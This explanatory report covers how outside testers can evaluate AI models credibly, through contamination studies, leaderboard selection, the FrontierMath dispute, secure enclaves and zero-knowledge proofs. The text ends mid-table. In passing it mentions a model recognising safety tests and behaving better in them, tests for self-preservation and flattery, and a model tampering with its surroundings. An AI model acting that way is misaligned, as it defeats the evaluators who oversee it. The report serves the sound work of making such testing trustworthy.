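Outsiders who test a model themselves don't have to rely on its developer's account, but they do need to protect their test questions. If they publish the test, anyone can check the answer key, repeat the test on another model and compare the scores. But the questions also spread across the web, where AI companies collect much of their training data. If the testers keep the questions secret, a high score is more likely to reflect real ability, but readers have to trust that the questions were sensible and the marking was correct.

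### How much contamination inflates a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. Models that had seen up to ten copies scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped close to the maximum.

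The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. Scores fell to almost zero when the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because the added randomness disrupted the memorised solutions.

A single copy did not raise scores, but the researchers estimate that it made almost all the models better at predicting the text of the official solutions than any amount of clean training would have. A test can therefore leak without visibly changing the score. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the biggest current models, so the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to them. A model that can already solve most of the problems may also use a leaked solution differently.

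Late in training, far fewer copies of the test questions are enough to raise a model's scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished its main training. One version was then trained on 15,000 clean practice examples, and another on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six complete benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean version. On two of the six, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

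Leaks seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

### When a company picks the score it publishes

A score can also mislead even if no questions leak, as happened with the 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score, like a chess rating. Visitors ask new questions every day, so a model can't simply memorise the test.

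Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. The 27 versions belonged to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. (Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

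Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good.

Arena is right that the two copies' scores differed only by chance, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that chance. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average. New votes on the released model would gradually correct the score, but many people would have seen the ranking by then. Arena said it would label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions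 in parallel.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the ones that score poorly. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score is the better remedy, because readers could then correct for the number of attempts.

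### Simple protections and their weaknesses

The most common protection is a held-out set of questions, which testers keep secret while publishing others to show what the test is like. Readers have to trust that the secret questions resemble the public ones. The set also becomes less secret with use, because testing a company's model normally means sending the questions to the company's servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, and not on the fully secret part. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps a reserve of questions for its AILuminate safety test that no model has processed.

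A company can instead promise not to record the questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such no-logging agreements have long kept outside tests confidential. But even an honest company might accidentally include the questions in a later training run. The tester can't inspect the company's servers, and the contract helps only if the tester discovers the breach.

Marker strings, often called canaries, help with tests that are already public. The test's author puts the same long, random sequence of characters in every file, and companies can filter out any page that contains it. This keeps the test out of training data only if companies choose to filter and the filter works. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carries such a string, but OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had ended up in GPT-4's training data by mistake. The string can also help detect such leaks.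 If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the model has almost certainly trained on a page that included it. But a model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions, because people can copy them into forum posts without it.

Testers can also replace the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, collects dated problems from online contests, so testers can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. This requires less trust in the company than a promise does, although the company still has to report that date honestly. The main drawback is that scores become harder to compare over time. If a new model scores five points higher than last year's, it may be better, or this year's questions may be easier. Retesting the old model on the new questions solves this, if the old model is still available.

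Even with these measures, the testers could change the test after they see the results. To rule that out, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the test beforehand. If the hash covers the answers and marking rules as well as the questions, an auditor would notice if anyone later dropped an awkward question or lowered the pass mark. If the testers hash each question separately, with its own random number, they can also publish a few old questions without revealing the others.

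A hash can't show that the questions stayed secret. Testers could also publish hashes of ten tests and later reveal only the one with the result they liked best, so they should have to account for every hash they publish.

### Detecting a leak from two scores

A tester with both public and secret questions can look for signs of contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 public questions and 65% on 200 equally hard secret ones. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 points for the public set and 3.4 points for the secret set. The standard error of the 15-point difference is √(2.8² + 3.4²), or about 4.4 points.

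The 15-point gap is therefore about 3.4 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The true gap probably lies between about 6 and 24 points.

This calculation assumes the two sets are equally hard. The best way to ensure this is to write all 400 questions first, then divide them at random. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, since 200 variations on ten problems would provide much less evidence, and that the testers used the same settings for both sets. Finally, it assumes that they did not pick out the most suspicious result from many models. Someone who checked 100 uncontaminated models would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one gap this big.

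Even a convincing gap doesn't show whether the company trained on the public questions deliberately, did so by accident, or practised on close imitations of them. The lack of a gap doesn't prove innocence either, because both sets may have leaked. Testers without a secret set can reword the public questions or change the numbers in them, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, but they then have to make sure that the new versions are no harder.

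### The FrontierMath dispute

The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and announced it in November 2024. The problems were new and mostly unpublished, so the test seemed well protected from contamination. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test.

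Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with others or reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

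There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but nobody outside the company could check. OpenAI had also run the December test itself. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

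Epoch's main remedy was to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions. This is a serious weakness because a company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones. For Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, Epoch kept 20 of the 48 entirely to itself, which largely answers Romer's objection for that set.

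The held-out problems have since allowed a comparison of scores, but the results are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the original tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it lacked. With so few held-out problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. However, this comparison would usually fail to detect a real advantage of 10 points.

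On Tier 4, the same model solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it hadn't. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown a similar pattern, solving 18% and 50% respectively, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting" in those scores. That is a fair reading, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an unfair advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

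Even when a problem is kept secret, a way to solve it may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

FrontierMath's most serious flaw turned out to be errors in its questions. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the known rate of uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

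Publication makes such errors easier to find. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that a widely used marking program scored MATH's official solutions at only about 70%, and they worked with the program's developers to fix it. They could do this because the test, the solutions and the program were all public.

Some tests don't need to be secret because they have no known answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Anyone can read the problems and verify a solution. But this works only where a computer can check the answer, so it can't replace secret tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

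### Testing one another's models

Results are also more credible when someone other than the developer runs the test. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, after Anthropic had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

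The Claude models did well at protecting secret instructions, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to get around their safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes. Error rates alone would have made the Claude models look better than they were for someone who needed an answer.

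OpenAI warned against treating the scores as a strict comparison because it knew its own models better and had built one test from conversations in which people had tricked particular models. Replaying those conversations to Claude could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. In another test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI corrected for the automatic grader's mistakes.

The exchange gave each company a result that the other had not selected, which a system card can't do. But the models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release. OpenAI also had to trust a rival with its test questions, because Anthropic's servers received them. Relations between the companies were poor, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month over an alleged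 breach of its terms. Even so, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies were close to agreeing on another round.

Government institutes have less reason to favour or harm a particular company. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain and several other countries have tested models jointly with the European Commission since November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round, published in July 2025, which tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The aim was to improve testing methods more than to rank models. If several institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they know the difference comes from how they ran it.

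Institutes can also get access that a rival would not get. CyberScoop reports that in 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute internal policy guidance, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards, so that the institute could look for ways to misuse the models for biological weapons.

Hazardous questions are harder to share, because a leak could help an attacker as well as spoil the test. MLCommons had outside suppliers write the AILuminate questions under strict non-disclosure terms, and did not share them widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards. Google later let outsiders test a Gemini model with some of the reserve questions, in a trial designed to hide the questions from Google and the model from the testers. Only the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, decrypted the questions and replies, and its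 staff marked the replies. Restricting access this tightly makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves few people to notice a bad question or a wrong mark.

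## Testing a secret model on secret questions in a secure enclave

To run a test, the questions and the model have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls that computer can normally read both. Contracts and reserve questions make a leak less likely but don't remove that access. The computer's operator cannot read what is inside a secure enclave, so a developer can load its model there and a tester can add the questions without either revealing its secret to the other.

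### How an enclave protects both sides

Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* that when people use somebody else's computer, the owner can read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Enclaves address both risks with secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing reports, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

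To keep data private, the chip creates a separate key every time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's recent ones can join an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the hardware has passed its checks. The machine also encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the main processor.

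To catch a substituted program, the parties use attestation, a report signed by the hardware that states which software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the resulting hashes. A tester who receives the report checks that:

- the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate;
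- the report includes a random number that the tester has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report;
- every hash matches the software that the tester expects.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The tester uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so the questions go only to the enclave that passed the checks.

A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't reveal what it does. To learn what it does, the tester needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Testers who can't rebuild the software themselves can rely on somebody else's rebuild. If even one honest person publishes a mismatch, everyone knows that the enclave isn't running the published code. The lowest layers can't be checked this way because Intel and AMD don't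 publish the source code of the firmware inside their chips, so users have to trust those companies.

Attestation is useful only if the software it identifies is secure. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that an enclave does not itself restrict what its software sends over the network. An administrator who could log in remotely could also change the code after the chip had signed the report. The software for a confidential test must therefore exclude remote login and most other ways of communicating with the outside world.

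### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

In a classic computer science puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. With an enclave, they could agree on a short program that reads both bank balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each would check the attestation before sending their balance.

A double-blind evaluation works in a similar way, with a model and a set of questions in place of the bank balances. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps, which the parties carry out with PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

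1. The developer and the tester agree to work together. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the questions and any code for marking the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, either side can upload a mock version, such as a fake model that accepts questions and returns dummy answers. The other side uses it to write and debug its own code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
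5. Each party uploads its real material and code, with passages of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

This procedure could support a claim that a model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests by showing that the enclave used the agreed requests and marking rule. It would not show that customers use the same model.

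Shiina and colleagues note that enclaves don't guarantee availability, so a developer who hosted the test could stop it and blame a technical fault. The parties could discourage this by agreeing in advance to disclose publicly that a test had started, even if it never finished.

### Letting each side hide some of its code

The two millionaires can both read the whole program, but an AI developer may not want a tester to read all the code that runs its model, and the tester may want to hide how it marks the answers. Each side would then have to approve code that it can't fully read, and hidden code might copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave.

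Trask and colleagues solve this by restricting what the hidden passages can do. Even a secret program consists of simple operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Many of these come from public libraries such as PyTorch, which clearly separate calculations from operations that use the network. The parties agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out or save it where it might get out. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden passages use nothing else. For example, a hidden line could multiply the tester's question by a secret table of weights, but it could not open a connection to the developer's servers.

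A secure enclave restricts where hidden code can send the questions, but not what the code can calculate. A model is itself a long series of additions and multiplications, so one that had learned to recognise safety tests and behave better in them could still do so inside the enclave.

The released result can also leak information about the questions. If the developer receives only a score between 0 and 1,000, the 1,001 possible values amount to about ten bits, or roughly one letter of ordinary computer text. Even code written to manipulate the score could therefore reveal almost nothing about the questions. A list of which requests the model refused would contain up to 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 letters. The safest arrangement is to send detailed results only to the tester.

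### From five public questions to a Google model

*TRUCE* (2024) was an early proposal to keep both a model and a benchmark secret in an enclave, which the benchmark's owner could host on a commercial cloud service. Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined tried the procedure the same year. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours to run once the material was in the enclave, and that each side could approve or block every computation.

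The 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five questions from a public biology dataset. Neither side risked exposing a secret, so the trial could show that the procedure worked but not that a company would trust it with a valuable model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a way for the public to use the results. In its design, the enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, then publishes it in a public log that exposes later changes. The developer also serves the model to customers from an enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log and attaches a signed statement to each answer. Customers can then confirm that they are using the model that was tested, which they can't do with a one-off evaluation.

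Their prototype ran three public benchmarks on a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each. It used Amazon enclaves without GPUs, which made it slow and expensive:

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processors, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Using the enclave multiplied the cost of running on ordinary processors by about 2.2. By the prices in the paper's table, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, a problem that later systems have largely removed.

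The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Their design can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, and they suggest that a developer could use the copy's results to sell the full model. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason not to accept the copy's results in place of the full model's in a safety test, where small differences in behaviour may matter.

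In August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind tests of a secret commercial model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was one of Google's smaller ones and ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused AILuminate questions from MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or replies.

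Trask and colleagues' technical paper on the pilot gives no scores, so it is evidence that the method can work with real secrets but not of how safely Gemini behaved. The paper also states that the enclave slowed the computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, and the paper reports no measurement from the pilot.

In the team's experience, legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than slow hardware. The researchers hope that standard procedures will eventually make a secure test as easy to recognise as the padlock browsers have used to mark secure websites.

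### How strong the guarantee was

Google's announcement states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and the technical paper refers to "cryptographic guarantees". The paper also describes three weaknesses, all of which left AVERI and Singapore's institute more dependent on Google.

The most important limitation is that the testers could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the permitted list, because Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary operations. Replacing these with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. These checks are meant to stop a developer's code from sending out the questions. AVERI knew they were incomplete and accepted this.

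Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the operating system and compare the hashes. Its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the testers relied partly on Google to check the hardware's evidence.

These weaknesses matter more in combination. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against the user. That assumption is reasonable when a tester wants to hide data from a neutral cloud company, but in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model and was the one party not supposed to see the questions.

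The pilot still protected the questions much better than sending them through Google's normal interface. The questions stayed out of Google's ordinary server records, and anyone at Google who wanted to read them would have had to find or build a way around the protections. But the arrangement relied partly on Google's honesty, so "guarantee" is too strong a word. A future test could reduce this reliance by using another company's cloud and letting the tester verify the attestation.

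A record of everything that leaves the enclave would help too. Shiina and colleagues built a system that logs the exact contents, recipient and purpose of each disclosure before it happens, and keeps the log in a separate enclave so that nobody can secretly alter it. The system slowed an AI agent's tasks by only about 0.44%. It was designed for people who give private information to AI agents, but a tester could use the same kind of log to look for leaked questions. The log would not reveal what a coded message means, and the researchers simply assume that a company would avoid leaving such suspicious evidence.

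*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for a public agency that uses AI to help assess grant applications. Even perfect attestation could show applicants only that the agency used the right model and scoring rules on an unaltered application, not that the assessment was fair.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tampered with its surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would immediately shut down. This may not work, because Asad and Grunseid describe attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a model that changed something later would not necessarily change that measurement. The parties would need additional software to keep checking after launch.

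### Physical attacks on enclaves

In attacks published since 2025, researchers with physical access to a server have attached equipment to its memory connections and extracted keys that the enclave was supposed to protect. These attacks show that Trask and colleagues were too optimistic in writing that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory. SecurityWeek reports that one of the attacks works on current Intel and AMD enclaves and also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

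Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers forged a report with nonsensical software hashes, and Intel's system still gave it the highest trust rating. A dishonest data centre could use such a forgery to make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, then read whatever the tester sent it.

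Intel (2025) replied that such attacks were out of scope, meaning that it had never promised to stop them. AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide a fix (The Hacker News, 2025). At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that manufacturers have given up some physical protection to make enclaves faster. They design enclaves mainly against attackers who control the machine's other software.

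That is a fair position for a manufacturer, but it means the parties to a test need to know where the machine is and who can open it, as well as whether the attestation is valid. In the Google pilot, the weights never left Google's cloud, so physical attacks mainly threatened the questions. If the tester hosted the enclave instead, the weights would be at risk, and the developer would have far more to lose. A guarded site that neither side controls would be fairer to both, although both would have to trust the guards.

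Attackers don't always need physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip. Testers therefore also have to reject hardware and firmware with known flaws.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to steal the secrets. The method therefore suits tests of public models better than tests of secret ones.

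### Measuring a model's internals without copying it

A tester who sees only a model's replies may miss an ability the model has learned to hide, or dangerous knowledge its developer failed to fully remove. Testers can look for these by examining the model's internal calculations, but developers worry that this would expose the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes doing the examination inside an enclave.

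The proposal adds a standard interface that would let the tester request certain measurements of the model's internal activity without reading the weights, and a controlled exit that would limit which measurements leave the enclave. Because developers may disagree about whom to trust, the proposal also describes three ways to set up the facility, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

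The controlled exit is essential because internal measurements can reveal weights. Suppose one part of a model multiplies four input numbers by four secret weights and adds up the results. Each time a tester sees the inputs and the total, they get one equation with four unknowns, so four suitable observations are enough to work out the weights exactly. Real models are much more complicated, but a tester who could take away unlimited measurements might still reconstruct parts of them. A summary, such as the fact that a deception detector reacted to 12 of 1,000 replies, would reveal far less.

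Testers don't always know in advance what they are looking for, and summaries may leave out an unexpected pattern that is visible only in the detailed measurements the exit is meant to hold back. Testers could explore those measurements inside the enclave and take away only their conclusions, but the exit's rules would have to allow for such open-ended work.

According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the parts designed for evaluation still have to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of this approach on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain used an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute to record the model's internal activity in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs.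 McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Because the weights were already public, the trial did not show whether a developer would accept the risk for a secret model.

The enclave made GLM-5.1 about 7% slower in normal use but 33% slower with the recording tool. The recording tool has to interrupt the model to copy out each measurement, so the main processor can't send instructions to the GPU in prerecorded batches. Asad and Grunseid found that an enclave adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In their simulation, producing one token took about 181 instructions. With the enclave, this took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single prerecorded batch.

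The percentages leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from the tool that records what happens inside the model. In one set of McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the recording tool, both without an enclave. Adding the enclave brought it to 2.168 seconds. Looking inside the model therefore made the task take about 3.5 times as long, and doing so confidentially made it take nearly five times as long. A better tool could interrupt only the layers that the tester wants to examine and run the rest in batches.

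### Models that need many processors

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models are too big for that. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange data constantly, and the enclave has to protect those exchanges too.

Within one machine, this is no longer a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid tested NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, which encrypt the data they send to one another:

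| Task | Hardware | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Running a smaller model with poorly configured software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Training a model | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they compared the same machines with and without protection. Their results roughly match the 5–7% for GLM-5.1 in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event. The under-5% figure in the Google paper is therefore plausible for ordinary question-and-answer tests, but too low for tests that examine a model's internals.

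A machine with eight B200s has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with three trillion parameters would need at least three of them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder. Trask and colleagues call a test across many machines their next milestone. The parties would have to check the attestation of every processor, because one compromised machine could leak its part of the model or the questions that passed through it.

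A larger system can also reveal facts about the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. A tester who rented 40 GPUs for a test could guess that size fairly well from the bill. Trask and colleagues plan to hide more of a model's internal design, but to hide its size, the developer might also have to rent more machines than the test needs.

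Some developers also use chips that can't run an enclave. The blogger elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support this kind of protection as of October 2025. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two options, building the protection into the AI chip or connecting an unprotected chip to an enclave on the main processor. Otherwise, a developer has to move its model to different hardware for the test and then show that the model behaves the same way there.

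*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that organisations could use for audits and what they have put in place. The programme for the November event, which OpenMined and Pour Demain organised, listed a proposal for a European pilot and a panel that included staff from the EU's AI Office.

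## Proving a claim about a model without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that shows a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Anyone can check it on an ordinary computer, even years later. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trust in the company that made the chip or the people who can open the machine. A company could use one to show, without revealing its model's weights, that the model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. In 2024 such proofs were practical only for small models, but two systems published in November 2026 work on models with 32 billion and 400 billion parameters.

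### From a fingerprint to a proven score

The basic procedure comes from South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides.) For the 98% claim, it would work like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a hash or a similar fingerprint. It can't change the weights later without the mismatch showing.
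2. It rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations that only the correct result satisfies.
3. It runs the model on all 1,000 requests and saves the replies.
4. For each request, it produces a proof that the weights behind the published fingerprint give that reply.
5. It combines these with a proof that the agreed marking rule counts 980 of the replies as refusals.
6. Anyone can run a short program that checks the combined proof against the fingerprint, the requests and the score.

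The company could skip the fifth step and publish the replies for readers to count, but that would release the 20 dangerous ones. If another AI model marks the replies, the company has to prove that model's calculations too.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) defines, for AI audits, the three properties a proof system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest company's proof of a true claim passes the check. *Soundness* means that a company whose model refused only 940 requests can't make a passing proof that it refused 980, except with a probability too small to matter. *Zero knowledge* means that readers learn nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals. In both of these 2024 systems, however, readers can learn the model's general architecture.

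Checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it, as with a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s for checking multiplications of tables of numbers. Language models spend most of their time on such multiplications, using large tables. Suppose a company claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 512 billion multiplications of individual numbers. Instead, the checker picks a random list of 8,000 numbers, *r*, and compares A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. This takes 192 million multiplications, about 2,700 times fewer. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number of about 2 billion, a wrong C passes with probability at most one in 2 billion, provided the company fixed C before it learned *r*.

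Freivalds's check hides nothing, because the checker sees all three tables. Zero-knowledge systems run similar random checks on committed values and mix in other random numbers so the results don't reveal the weights.

A mathematically sound proof system still depends on correctly written software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic and its partners used the proof language Lean to verify FlashProve's design. They warn that their paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. A bug in the checking program could let a false claim pass, and a bug in the proving program could leak the model's weights.

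A zero-knowledge proof hides the company's model from the tester but not the tester's questions from the company, which has to see them to run the calculation. A tester who wants to keep the questions secret and reuse them still needs an enclave or a trusted intermediary.

### Larger models and faster proofs

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested in 2024 was a nanoGPT model with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key. In February 2026, *Jolt Atlas* reported proving a nanoGPT model of about the same size in 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with a published time of 237 seconds for ezkl, the software South and colleagues used. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could already handle models with up to 13 billion parameters, but a proof took about 15 minutes.

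The two systems from November 2026 are much faster. FlashProve is one of them, and Solberg describes the other in *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model | Parameters | Length of text | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
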